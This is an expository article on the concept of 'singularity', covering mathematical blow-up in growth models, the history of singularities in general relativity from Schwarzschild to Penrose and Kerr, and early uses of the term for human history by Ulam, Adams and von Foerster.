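# The Technological Singularity as a Borrowed Concept, from General Relativity to Vinge and Kurzweil

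## What a singularity is, and three ways growth can run away

The technological singularity is a supposed point or period of technological change so great that human affairs as we know them would not continue past it. In most accounts, the change begins when machines surpass human intelligence. Writers on technology borrowed the word from mathematicians, who use it for a point where a function breaks down, and physicists, who use it for a region where, in the words of Einstein Online's entry *singularity*, "spacetime simply comes to an end".

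*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine senses of "singularity" in the literature, from accelerating change in general to the moment when progress stops speeding up and starts to slow. Most of the confusion comes from three claims that people often combine: that some quantity will reach infinity at a particular date, that nobody can foresee the future beyond some point, and that machines will improve themselves at a runaway pace.

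The claim that growth becomes infinite is the closest to the mathematics, and it has the fewest defenders. Sandberg found few people, if any, who think infinite progress plausible, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, was not sure that anyone working on such models expects it. The novelist Vernor Vinge (2005), who popularised the term, described a singularity as "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in *The Six Epochs* (2005) that even the extreme growth rates he expected would be finite. The claim still matters because it is the source of the picture of a curve rising towards a vertical asymptote, which forecasters sometimes keep even when their equations have no such asymptote.

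The claim about foresight is that there is a prediction horizon, a limit beyond which present minds cannot foresee or understand events. This could be true even if nothing grew to infinity. The usual argument for it starts with chess. To know where a very strong chess program will move, you would have to play as well as the program does. By the same reasoning, nobody could work out what a much more intelligent mind would do without being that intelligent, so a world run by such minds would be past the horizon.

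Self-improvement is a proposed cause of runaway growth. Machines able to design better machines would produce successors that are even better designers, leading to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence. On the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) compared the strong version of this claim to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average stays below one, the process dies out, even though the machines are improving themselves.

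None of these claims entails the others. A quantity can follow a formula that takes it to infinity on a certain date and still be predictable on every day before then. Self-improving machines might run into diminishing returns and settle at a level that people understand quite well. Yudkowsky sorted believers into schools of accelerating change, an unforeseeable future and an intelligence explosion, and argued that their bold claims conflict, although their modest claims support one another. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computing power smoothly to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, is making a forecast that a strict prediction horizon rules out. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds take it over.

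Yudkowsky's first school believes in acceleration, which is a good deal weaker than infinity. How much weaker is a question for mathematics.

### A point where a function breaks down

The simplest example of a mathematical singularity is the function 1/x at x = 0. Its value is 10 at x = 0.1, 100 at 0.01, and 1,000 at 0.001, and it eventually exceeds any given number as x shrinks toward zero. At zero it has no value, because division by zero is undefined. "Infinity" here describes the function's unlimited growth near zero rather than a value it reaches.

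A function can have a singularity at a point without growing toward infinity there. MathWorld's *Singularity* defines a singularity as a point where an equation or surface "blows up or becomes degenerate", and "degenerate" covers many cases. The absolute value function, which removes the minus sign from negative numbers, has a sharp corner at zero, where its value is 0 but its slope is undefined. Some singularities can also be removed. The expression x²/x is undefined at zero because it requires division by zero, but it equals x everywhere else, so giving it the value 0 there removes the singularity.

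The important case for forecasts is a quantity that passes every finite level before a definite date. Fast growth alone does not produce this behavior, which mathematicians call a blow-up or finite-time singularity.

### Three growth rules from the same start

Suppose that a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at first by 2% a year. Write dx/dt for the speed at which x is growing at a given moment. Three rules agree with that starting point:

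- exponential growth: dx/dt = 0.02x
- double exponential growth: dx/dt = 0.02x(1 + ln x)
- hyperbolic growth: dx/dt = 0.02x²

Here ln x is the natural logarithm, which is 0 when x is 1 and rises by about 0.69 each time x doubles.

The three rules differ in how strongly the size of x feeds back into its growth. Ord explains one of them by treating x as the number of AI researchers working to produce more AI researchers, and the same example can illustrate all three. If each researcher contributes a fixed amount, however many colleagues there are, growth is exponential and the rate stays at 2% a year. If colleagues help one another a little, so that each contribution rises with the logarithm of the total, growth is double exponential. The percentage rate then rises exponentially, to 3.3% after 25 years and 5.3% after 49. If each contribution rises in proportion to the total, growth is hyperbolic,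 and the rate reaches 4% after 25 years, when x has doubled, and 100% after 49.

Each rule has an exact solution. Exponential growth gives x = e^(0.02t), where t is the number of years and e is about 2.718. Double exponential growth gives x = e^(e^(0.02t) − 1), where the exponent itself grows exponentially. Hyperbolic growth gives x = 50/(50 − t), which again has the form of the function 1/x, with the time left until year 50 in place of the distance to zero.

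| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 3.41 | 5.00 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 5.28 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 100 | 7.39 | 595 | no value |

Under the hyperbolic rule, x becomes infinite at 50 years because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. It takes 25 years for x to go from 1 to 2, another 12.5 to reach 4, and another 6.25 to reach 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Under the exponential rule, every doubling takes 34.7 years, so x keeps growing but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

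In double exponential growth, the doublings also get shorter indefinitely. The first four take about 26, 17, 13 and 10 years, and the hundredth takes about half a year. But they do not shorten quickly enough for x to become infinite at a finite date. Far along the curve, the nth doubling takes roughly 50/n years, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows slowly but eventually exceeds any number. All the doublings together therefore take infinite time, and x is finite at every date. By year 200, x is about 2 × 10²³, compared with 55 for exponential growth.

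Ord gives the general test. If dx/dt = f(x), then climbing a small step dx takes the time dx/f(x), and adding up those times from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the blow-up:

t* = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from the starting value of x to infinity.

If f(x) is always positive, so that growth never stalls, a finite t* means that x blows up at that date. The integral is exactly 50 for the hyperbolic rule and infinite for the other two.

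A small change to the double exponential rule can produce a blow-up. Squaring the bracket, to give dx/dt = 0.02x(1 + ln x)², produces one that also falls in year 50. This curve stays above the hyperbola on the way there, so hyperbolic growth is only the simplest kind of blow-up. Ord also warns that a rising growth rate doesn't necessarily lead to a blow-up. A quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, and continues in the same steps, grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity.

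### Alike at first, and only one with a date

After ten years, the double exponential and hyperbolic curves differ by less than 0.2%. No statistic about technology or the economy is that accurate. Even the plain exponential is only about 2% behind them, so an observer with ten years of slightly noisy data would have little basis for choosing among the three. By year 40 the choice is easy, but a forecast made then gives only ten years' warning of the hyperbolic curve's singularity in year 50, compared with forty years for a forecast made in year 10.

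A longer record helps less than one might hope. The rule dx/dt = 0.02x^1.01 differs from the exponential rule only by a hundredth in the exponent, but it blows up in year 5,000. After a century it stands at 7.54, while the exponential stands at 7.39. It is just as easy to predict a blow-up that never comes. Suppose x follows the hyperbolic rule until it reaches 1,000, then grows at a constant percentage rate. The record will match the hyperbola perfectly until about two and a half weeks before the predicted blow-up. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the rule, measurements over a finite stretch can neither confirm a coming blow-up nor exclude one. They are still evidence, but limited, because the test depends on f(x) at all higher levels of x, including those nobody has yet seen.

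Growth may also follow an S-curve, which begins almost exponentially, then slows and levels off at a limit. Under the rule dx/dt = 0.02x − 0.02x²/1000, the limit is 1,000. After 49 years the curve is at 2.66, the same as the exponential to two decimal places, and it takes about 345 years to reach half its limit.

Of the three runaway curves, only the hyperbola has a special date, when its value becomes infinite. An exponential has the same shape everywhere, so a graph that starts 100 years later matches the original exactly once its vertical scale is adjusted. The curve can seem to bend sharply upwards at some moment, but that moment changes with the scale of the graph. Double exponential growth speeds up in percentage terms, but its formula still gives a finite value for every year. Naming a singular year on either curve requires some other criterion, such as the level of computing power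 at which machines would match the human brain, and the date then depends on the level chosen.

The hyperbola's date comes from the equation itself, and it doesn't depend on the scale of the plot. If we plot the logarithm of x, the exponential becomes a straight line and the double exponential becomes roughly an ordinary exponential. The hyperbola still goes to infinity in year 50, because the logarithm of a number that grows without bound also grows without bound.

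A date of this kind is only as reliable as the rule and the numbers used to calculate it. With a starting rate of 1.9% instead of 2%, the hyperbola blows up in the 53rd year instead of the 50th. Most of the growth also comes at the end. x is 50 with a year to go, 500 with about five weeks to go and 5,000 with less than four days to go, so the date depends on the rule holding at levels far above any in the earlier record.

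## How general relativity came to speak of singularities, 1915 to 1970

General relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, produced its first infinities within two months of its completion in November 1915. Physicists took about fifty years to work out which infinities were faults in the formulas and which were predictions about the world. In the theory, mass and energy curve spacetime, and light and freely falling bodies follow the straightest paths the curvature allows. A solution of Einstein's equations is a metric, a formula that converts differences between coordinates into the times and distances that clocks and rulers would measure.

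The astronomer Karl Schwarzschild found the first exact solution, for the space around a single point of mass. In its modern form, the metric multiplies the square of a time difference by 1 − rₛ/r and the square of a radial distance by 1/(1 − rₛ/r). The coordinate r is defined so that a sphere at r has area 4πr², and rₛ = 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass and c the speed of light. The length rₛ, called the Schwarzschild radius, is about 3 kilometres for the Sun and just under a centimetre for the Earth.

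The formula fails at two radii. At r = rₛ the time factor is zero and the radial factor is one divided by zero, while at r = 0 the fraction rₛ/r is undefined. Schwarzschild (1916), in *On the Gravitational Field of a Mass Point according to Einstein's Theory*, had only one such point, because his radial coordinate was zero where the modern r equals rₛ. The location of the discontinuity depended on a free constant in his equations, which he chose to place the discontinuity at the origin, where the mass was. *David Hilbert and the origin of the “Schwarzschild solution”* traces the modern form to the mathematician David Hilbert.

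### Two bad radii, one infinite curvature

Coordinates can fail where nothing is wrong. All the lines of longitude meet at the North Pole, so longitude has no single value there, but the ice is just like the ice around it. One way to catch such a failure is to calculate something whose value does not depend on the coordinates. For curvature, physicists often use the Kretschmann scalar, K, which combines the squares of the components of curvature into one number. Brook and Stevens (2025), in *Penrose's singularity theorem and the Kerr space-time*, give the formula for a rotating black hole. With no rotation it reduces to K = 48G²M²/(c⁴r⁶), which has these values for one solar mass:

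| r | K, in units of 1/metre⁴ |
|---|---|
| 2.95 km (the Schwarzschild radius) | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 km | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 m | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
| 1 mm | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 0 | no value |

The Kretschmann scalar K, a measure of curvature, remains finite at the Schwarzschild radius. Each halving of r multiplies K by 64, so it grows without bound as r approaches 0, much as 1/x does near zero. At the Schwarzschild radius K equals 12/rₛ⁴, so it is smaller there for a heavier mass, which has a larger rₛ.

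To prove that a traveller could pass through rₛ, somebody had to find coordinates that work on both sides of it, because a finite K is not enough.

### The "Schwarzschild singularity"

Senovilla and Garfinkle (2014), in *The 1965 Penrose singularity theorem*, recount that the astronomer Arthur Eddington wrote down coordinates that work at the Schwarzschild radius, rₛ, in 1924. In 1933 the cosmologist Georges Lemaître proved that the "Schwarzschild singularity", as physicists called the problem at rₛ, was fictitious. He was studying expanding models of the universe, and the singularity conflicted with them. If no mass could be smaller than its Schwarzschild radius, the universe could never have been less than about a billion light-years in radius. Neither result made much difference at the time, and the confusion lasted for almost forty more years.

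Einstein never gave up the older view. In 1935 he and Nathan Rosen described flat, empty spacetime, which has no curvature anywhere, in the coordinates of a steadily accelerating observer. The time factor in their metric is proportional to x², so it vanishes at x = 0, and they concluded that this surface was a singularity where mass or energy was concentrated. Norton (2024), in *Einstein Against Singularities*, denies that this was a beginner's error. On his reading, Einstein was studying the formulas themselves and allowed only one-to-one changes of coordinates. The accelerating coordinates assign infinitely many times to a single event at x = 0, so no such change can repair them. The Schwarzschild coordinates fail in the same way at rₛ.

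In 1939 Einstein tried to show that matter never contracts as far as rₛ. He imagined a cloud of particles circling a common centre, whose motion kept them from falling inward. The University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0410 Einstein for Everyone* explains that smaller orbits require higher speeds, and that at a limiting orbit the particles would have to move at the speed of light. That orbit lies at 1.5 rₛ, so a cloud of this kind cannot shrink to rₛ. The calculation is sound, but it assumes that the particles stay in circular orbits, so it doesn't show what happens to matter when nothing stops it from falling inward.

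J. Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder calculated such a collapse in a paper published in September 1939, a month before Einstein's. Physicists already knew that white dwarfs and neutron stars above a certain mass cannot support themselves. Oppenheimer and Snyder modelled the star as a ball of dust, meaning matter without pressure, collapsing under its own gravity. Measured by a clock moving with the dust, the ball passes rₛ without incident and shrinks to zero size in a finite time. A dust ball with the Sun's mass and size, released from rest, would take about half an hour. Towards the end, its density grows as the inverse square of the time left, which is a blow-up in the mathematical sense. To a distant observer, the star seems to approach rₛ without reaching it, because light from its surface arrives ever redder and later.

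The coordinates that cleared up the confusion are simple. The mathematician Roger Penrose, in *Gravitational Collapse*, replaces the time t with

v = t + r + 2m log(r − 2m),

where 2m is the Schwarzschild radius and the units make c equal to 1. The new label stays constant along each ingoing ray of light. For a falling body, t runs to infinity at the Schwarzschild radius while the logarithm runs to minus infinity, and their sum stays finite. With v in place of t, no term in the metric becomes infinite before r = 0. This was Eddington's old idea, which David Finkelstein published again in 1958.

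### Crossing the horizon

The surface at rₛ is an event horizon, the boundary of a region from which no signal reaches an outside observer. Someone falling through it notices nothing unusual and sees her watch run normally, but outside observers see her slow down and fade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009, revised 2025), no local measurement could find the horizon, even in principle. Its position depends on the whole future of the spacetime, including what falls into the black hole later.

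She may not arrive alive, though. Gravity pulls harder on her feet than on her head, and at the horizon of a black hole of one solar mass the difference is about a billion times the Earth's surface gravity for every metre of height. At the horizon of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, which has about 4 million solar masses, the difference is less than a ten-thousandth of the Earth's surface gravity per metre.

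Inside the horizon, 1 − rₛ/r is negative, and this swaps the roles of r and t. Moving to smaller r is now the passage of time, so she can no more avoid r = 0 than she can avoid next week. The longest time that any path can take to get there comes from holding every other coordinate fixed:

τ = ∫ dr/(c√(rₛ/r − 1)), taken from 0 to rₛ, which equals πGM/c³.

An astronaut who crosses the horizon of a non-rotating black hole of one solar mass reaches the singularity within about 15 microseconds, and no rocket can extend that limit. If she falls from rest at a great distance and never fires an engine, she has less than 7 microseconds. For a black hole as massive as the one at the center of the Milky Way, the maximum is about a minute.

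Inside the horizon of a non-rotating black hole, the radial coordinate r measures time, so the singularity lies in the future of anyone who falls in rather than at a point in the middle. *Black hole singularity is a surface not a point* (2026) argues against the common picture of a central point, and notes that neighbouring regions lose causal contact as they collapse.

### The singularity in the past

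A different singularity had appeared in cosmology. In 1922 the mathematician Alexander Friedmann found solutions in which the whole universe expands or contracts. The density of matter in such a universe is proportional to 1/a³, where a is the universe's size. Unless the cosmological constant (a term in Einstein's equations that can push space apart) is large enough, a was zero a finite time ago, which makes the density infinite. Friedmann spoke of a "creation time". This singularity lies in the past of everything in the universe, unlike the one at the end of a star's collapse.

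The initial singularity could have resulted from assuming perfect symmetry. If every part of a model universe moves directly away from every other part, running the model backwards brings everything together at once. Lemaître therefore tried a universe that expands at different rates in different directions, and it still began with a singularity. In 1955 the physicist Amal Kumar Raychaudhuri proved more generally that expanding dust that moves freely without rotating must have had infinite density at some finite time in the past, however unevenly it is spread. But real matter has pressure and rotates, and either of these might have prevented the infinite density.

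Physicists had the same doubt about collapsing stars. According to the University of Southampton's *Singularity Theorems*, many dismissed Oppenheimer and Snyder's result because they thought the singularity came from the assumed spherical symmetry. In a perfectly round star, all the matter falls to the centre, but in a lopsided one the pieces might miss each other and fly out again.

### Penrose's theorem

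Penrose (1965), in *Gravitational Collapse and Space-Time Singularities*, dropped the assumption of symmetry. Astronomers had recently discovered quasars, whose enormous energy output suggested the collapse of a million or more solar masses, so the question now mattered to astronomy. Penrose used the trapped surface as a sign that collapse had gone too far to stop, whatever the shape of the star.

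If every point on an ordinary sphere in empty space flashes at once, one shell of light travels inwards and shrinks, and another travels outwards and grows. If the sphere is a trapped surface, both shells shrink, because gravity drags even the outgoing light inwards. Any sphere inside the horizon of a Schwarzschild black hole is trapped. The condition that both shells shrink is an inequality, so it still holds if the star has a small dent or ripple, which is why the theorem also applies to lopsided collapse.

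Penrose also assumed that the local energy density is never negative. Gravity then only ever focuses light. Let C be the rate at which a bundle of rays is converging, as a fraction of its area per unit of distance λ along the rays. Raychaudhuri's equation, applied to light, gives

dC/dλ ≥ C²/2.

This is at least as fast as hyperbolic growth, so C reaches infinity within a distance of 2/C₀, where C₀ is its starting value. The infinity means only that rays cross, as they do at the focus of a magnifying glass, and rays can cross in flat spacetime too.

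The last main assumption is about the starting point. Penrose supposed that space at some initial moment is infinite in extent, and that every path of light or matter, traced back, crosses that moment exactly once. The proof then goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose that every ray of light can continue for ever. Consider the region that a trapped surface can influence. Rays that leave the surface at right angles form the edge of this region.
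2. Each of those rays reaches a crossing within a finite distance. Past the crossing it runs inside the region and no longer belongs to the edge.
3. The edge therefore consists of finite pieces of rays that all start from a closed surface. It must itself be closed and finite, a three-dimensional relative of the surface of a ball.
4. Trace a path back from each point of the edge to the initial moment. This lays the closed edge out over the initial space without folds, and a closed space can only be laid out in that way if it covers everything. But the initial space is infinite, and the edge is not.

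So at least one ray cannot continue forever. Penrose concluded that if spacetime contains no actual singularities, then inside the collapsing object either negative energy occurs, Einstein's equations fail, spacetime is incomplete, or the concept of spacetime stops making sense at high curvature.

Penrose's theorem is more general than Raychaudhuri's result, but it doesn't identify the singularity as an infinite density or give its location, as Raychaudhuri's did. Senovilla and Garfinkle note that mathematicians can prove that curvature along certain incomplete paths grows no faster than the inverse square of the time left, but cannot prove in general that it grows without limit. The theorem also assumes that a trapped surface already exists, so whether a given star will form one is a separate problem.

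### Hawking's extension and the meaning of the word

Stephen Hawking saw within months that the argument also works backwards in time. An expanding universe that is nearly the same everywhere contains reversed trapped surfaces, whose light shells shrink when followed into the past. In one of his theorems, Hawking assumed that at some moment every part of space is expanding at a rate of at least H, the speed of recession divided by distance. If gravity always attracts, no path of matter extends further into the past than 1/H. At the present rate of expansion, that limit is about 14 billion years. The condition on gravity is stronger than Penrose's, and cosmologists have had to relax it because gravity repels in models of inflation, a burst of accelerating expansion in the early universe.

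In 1970 Hawking and Penrose published a joint theorem that does not need the special initial moment. It assumes that gravity is attractive, that no path loops back into its own past, and that curvature is not too specially arranged. If there is also a trapped surface, a spatially closed universe, or a point whose light rays reconverge, then some path of light or matter must be incomplete.

The theorems changed what relativists mean by "singularity". Most of them now count a spacetime as singular if it contains an incomplete path, one that ends after a finite time and cannot be continued. This was the established meaning by the time Vernor Vinge borrowed the word for technology. Infinite density would be a poor definition because Schwarzschild's solution has a singularity but contains no matter, so its density is zero everywhere. Infinite curvature does not work either, because a path can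 end where the curvature is not infinite. An ant walking straight up a paper cone with its tip cut off runs out of paper after a finite distance, although the paper is still flat in the geometer's sense. Physicists know of no kind of infinite curvature that always accompanies an incomplete path, or that always produces one.

A definition by paths also needs care, because cutting a hole in a flat spacetime makes paths end there. The definition therefore applies only to spacetimes that cannot be extended further. Even in flat spacetime, a rocket whose acceleration rises without limit can follow a finite path that has no continuation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a "semiofficial" definition that uses a technical measure of length to handle such cases, but says that no strict definition has satisfied everyone.

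Defining a singularity by the path also avoids treating it as a place or an event, since a location requires a well-behaved metric and a singularity has none. On this account, the Big Bang did not occur at any moment. No event corresponds to cosmic time zero, and if cosmologists used the logarithm of time instead, zero would become minus infinity. That change would not make the past any longer, because a clock carried along any path back would still measure a finite time.

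### What singularities do to prediction

The laws of physics determine conditions at one time from conditions at another, but they cannot do this where spacetime breaks down. If a singularity were visible from outside, the laws would not restrict what could come out of it. The philosopher John Earman gave television sets and lost socks as examples. Penrose had noticed in 1965 that the equations allow a visible singularity. If a rotating black hole had too much spin for its mass, it would have no horizon to hide its singularity.

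In 1969 Roger Penrose conjectured that every singularity formed in realistic collapse is hidden behind an event horizon, a hypothesis physicists call weak cosmic censorship. If he is right, people outside the horizon can calculate their own future without knowing anything about the interior. Theorists have since found counterexamples to several precise versions of the conjecture and continue to revise it.

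Strong cosmic censorship concerns observers who fall into black holes. It holds that, except in specially arranged cases, initial conditions determine everything that happens in spacetime. Roy Kerr's 1963 exact solution for a rotating black hole seems to contradict it, because the black hole has an inner horizon inside its event horizon, and initial conditions outside the black hole do not determine what lies beyond that inner horizon. Most relativists expect small disturbances to wreck the inner horizon in a real black hole. Whether a given version of strong censorship holds depends on how thoroughly they do so, and there is evidence that some versions are false.

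Hawking argued that black holes limit prediction even outside their horizons. He had calculated in 1974 that they give off heat, lose mass and should eventually disappear. Seen from outside, a settled black hole has only a mass, a spin and an electric charge, whatever went into it. In *Breakdown of Predictability in Gravitational Collapse* (1976), Hawking argued that its radiation reveals nothing more, because every pattern of particles consistent with those three numbers is equally likely. The details of what fell in are therefore lost when the black hole disappears. Ordinary quantum mechanics predicts only probabilities for measurements, but a complete description of a closed system at one time still fixes its complete description later. Hawking's calculation broke that rule. He thought this limited prediction beyond the uncertainty principle, and that a better theory would not remove the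 limit. In 2004 he changed his mind and accepted that the information survives.

### Do real black holes contain singularities?

In *Do Black Holes have Singularities?*, Kerr (2023) reopened the question of what the theorems prove. He objects that Penrose proved only that some light rays have finite length, and that Penrose and Hawking then assumed that such rays end in singularities. His counterexamples come from his own solution, in which every point has light rays of finite length passing through it that approach a horizon without ending in a singularity. He concludes that nobody has proved that black holes formed from real bodies contain singularities.

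Brook and Stevens tested the argument on a black hole with mass 1 and rotation parameter ½, in units where its outer horizon is at r = 1.87 and its inner horizon at 0.13. They confirmed that a surface between the horizons, at r = 0.87, is trapped, and traced a light ray inwards from it. The ray crossed the inner horizon after a finite distance, with nothing unusual happening, and stopped only at r = 0, where the curvature is infinite. If spacetime consists only of the part outside the inner horizon, Penrose's theorem applies and the ray is incomplete, but the curvature where it ends is finite and the ray could have continued. If spacetime includes the part beyond the inner horizon, initial conditions no longer determine everything, so one of Penrose's assumptions fails and the theorem does not apply there.

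Kerr is therefore right that the theorem does not prove that curvature becomes infinite. His examples are weaker evidence that black holes are free of problems, because continuing past the inner horizon means giving up the determinism that the theorem assumed. His exact solution still contains a ring-shaped singularity. *The $C^0$-inextendibility of Kerr spacetimes* (2026) proves that spacetime cannot continue past the ring even if the metric need only be continuous. It also proves that if a freely falling body's path ends after a finite time in the full solution, it ends at the ring.

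Few relativists think that real black holes look like this inside. Near the inner horizon, streams of infalling and outgoing radiation meet at higher and higher energies, and the curvature rises steeply, a process called mass inflation. *Black hole singularity is a surface not a point* argues that this almost certainly cuts off Kerr's geometry at the inner horizon and causes a collapse to a singularity there. *The formation of a weak null singularity in the interior of generic rotating black holes* (2026) considers a milder possibility, in which the curvature becomes infinite but the metric remains continuous. If either is correct, a real rotating black hole does have a singularity, though not the one in Kerr's solution.

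All of this assumes that general relativity holds at any curvature, which most physicists doubt. In *Towards a Non-singular Paradigm of Black Hole Physics*, Carballo-Rubio, Di Filippo and colleagues (2025) compare singularities to shock waves. The equations of fluid flow make a shock infinitely sharp, but a real shock has thickness because the fluid consists of molecules. Carballo-Rubio and colleagues survey "regular" black holes, which trap light as ordinary ones do but have a core where paths continue and curvature stays finite. These models usually avoid Penrose's theorem by allowing negative energy or by changing Einstein's equations at high curvature.

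Theorists long described regular black holes without showing how one could form. *Dynamical Formation of Regular Black Holes* (2024) adds an infinite series of terms in increasingly high powers of curvature to Einstein's equations, and finds that collapsing matter then produces a regular black hole under very general conditions. *Regular black holes from Oppenheimer-Snyder collapse* (2025) repeats the 1939 calculation with these extra terms. The dust ball no longer ends in a singularity if the series is infinite, but a weaker singularity remains if the series is cut off after any finite number of terms.

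These results began in spacetimes of five or more dimensions, and *Regular black holes from pure gravity in four dimensions* (2026) addresses the four-dimensional case. Most of the models are also perfectly spherical, as Oppenheimer and Snyder's was. Regular black holes often have inner horizons, which may be unstable. No observation from outside could settle what the interior is like. If regular black holes exist, some may lack event horizons as well as singularities, since Carballo-Rubio and colleagues note that the region of trapped light could disappear after a finite time and release whatever it held.

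## Singularities in human history before Vinge, 1958 to 1965

The first known use of "singularity" for an event in human history is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote it after the death in February 1957 of his friend von Neumann, a founder of game theory and of the theory of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs "could not continue" in their familiar form.

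The sentence is Ulam's report of a conversation, though writers often attribute it to von Neumann. Ulam gave no date, used no quotation marks and did not say who came up with the word "singularity". Just before it, he directly quoted von Neumann's worry that people might lose interest in abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". He then presented the conversation as another remark about changing ways of life. Ulam did not connect it with thinking machines, although von Neumann spent his last years on a theory of automata. Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), thought that von Neumann had only normal progress in mind.

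### What makes a singularity "essential"

The term "essential singularity" has an exact meaning in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. A complex number has the form x + iy, where i is the square root of −1, and mathematicians picture it as a point on a plane. A complex variable z can therefore approach zero from any direction, and a function's behaviour near zero may depend on that direction.

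The standard example is e^(1/z). As z approaches zero through the positive numbers, the function grows without bound, from about 22,000 at z = 0.1 to about 2.7 × 10⁴³ at z = 0.01. As z approaches zero through the negative numbers, the function shrinks toward zero, from 0.000045 at z = −0.1 to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at z = −0.01. As z approaches zero along the imaginary axis, the function's absolute value is always 1, and its value moves around a circle faster and faster without settling anywhere.

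Along other routes the function takes every other value except zero. For example, it equals 5 when 1/z = ln 5 + 2πik for any whole number k, because adding 2πi to an exponent leaves the result unchanged. The solution is 0.15 from zero when k = 1, 0.016 when k = 10, and 0.00016 when k = 1,000. The function therefore equals 5 infinitely often inside any disc around zero, however small. The same is true of every other number except 0, which an exponential never equals. The French mathematician Émile Picard proved that near every isolated essential singularity, a function takes each value infinitely often, with at most one exception.

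The function 1/z, by contrast, grows without limit in size as z approaches zero from any direction, and mathematicians call such a point a pole. The hyperbola that goes to infinity in year 50 has a pole there. Read literally, Ulam's phrase describes something stranger than growth to infinity at a date, because a function has no limit at an essential singularity, not even an infinite one. If a historical quantity followed e^(1/(T − t)), where t is the time, it would rise towards the year T faster than any hyperbola and start again just afterwards from almost nothing. Ulam gave no formula, and he may have used "essential" only for emphasis, but most readers of the *Bulletin* would have known the technical sense.

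A page later, Ulam took another term from the same branch of mathematics. He wrote that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his view of the future "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation works because the values of many functions on one small patch determine their values elsewhere. The series 1 + z + z² + z³ and so on has a finite total only when the absolute value of z is less than 1, and the total is then 1/(1 − z). That formula also gives 1/4 at z = −3, although the running total of the series swings more and more widely there.

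Singularities obstruct the method. The formula has no value at z = 1, and a series of this kind converges only as far out as the nearest singularity. A mathematician can usually get past a singularity by going around it in the complex plane. Time has only one dimension, so a forecaster who extends the past into the future cannot go around one.

Together, the two remarks would make an early version of the prediction horizon, but the link between them is an inference that Ulam did not draw. He was describing von Neumann's forecasts of politics and war, and he called most of those made before and during the Second World War "amazingly correct". Von Neumann also expected another calamity almost immediately after the war, and it never came. Ulam's explanation, which has nothing to do with accelerating technology, was that von Neumann took too rational a view of historical events, possibly under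 the influence of game theory.

Both terms come from mathematics. Ulam could have borrowed little from cosmology in 1958, when physicists were still trying to understand the Schwarzschild radius. Penrose did not publish his singularity theorem until 1965.

### Henry Adams and the year 1921

Ulam did not say when the singularity would arrive. Half a century earlier, the American historian Henry Adams had predicted that human thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), he supposed that each phase of thought lasts the square root of the number of years that the previous one lasted. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would be followed by an electrical phase of about 17 years and then an "ethereal" phase of about four. The rule depends on the unit of time. If one counts in months, the electrical phase lasts only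 5 years. Adams also got his limit by stopping after the ethereal phase. Repeated square roots approach 1, so any further phases would each last more than a year and would never converge on a date.

### An equation for world population

On 4 November 1960 the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Unlike Ulam and Adams, they fitted an equation to historical data. The equation rose to infinity at a finite time, which they called "the interesting singularity" and put at about 2027. They were using "singularity" in its strict mathematical sense, two years after Ulam's memoir.

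They started from a population in which everyone has the same chance of giving birth or dying in a given year. Such a population grows exponentially. Ecologists usually then assumed that competition for food and space slows growth, which produces an S-curve. The curve fitted fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that people are different because they communicate. Animals that cannot communicate well play a game against each other in which one's gain is nearly always another's loss. People form coalitions, and in the extreme case the whole population acts as a single player against nature. A larger population may then be a stronger player, so that growth per head rises with N, the number of people, instead of falling. The authors wrote this as

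dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k),

where a₀ and k are constants to estimate from the data. The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K depends on the other constants and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. With k = 1 this is the ordinary hyperbolic rule.

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding those that seemed to copy one another. The best fit was

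N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The estimates were typically about 7% off the curve. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, and at any moment the next doubling takes about half the time left.

The uncertainty in t₀ was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was for show. The decimal .87 narrows the date only to a few days in mid-November. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* explains that the 13th, a Friday, was also von Foerster's birthday. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he did not really believe in the infinity and used it to draw attention to population growth. In another joke, he and his co-authors ran the curve backwards to find when N was 1, the time of "Adam", and got 200 billion years ago, which is far more than any estimate of the age of the universe.

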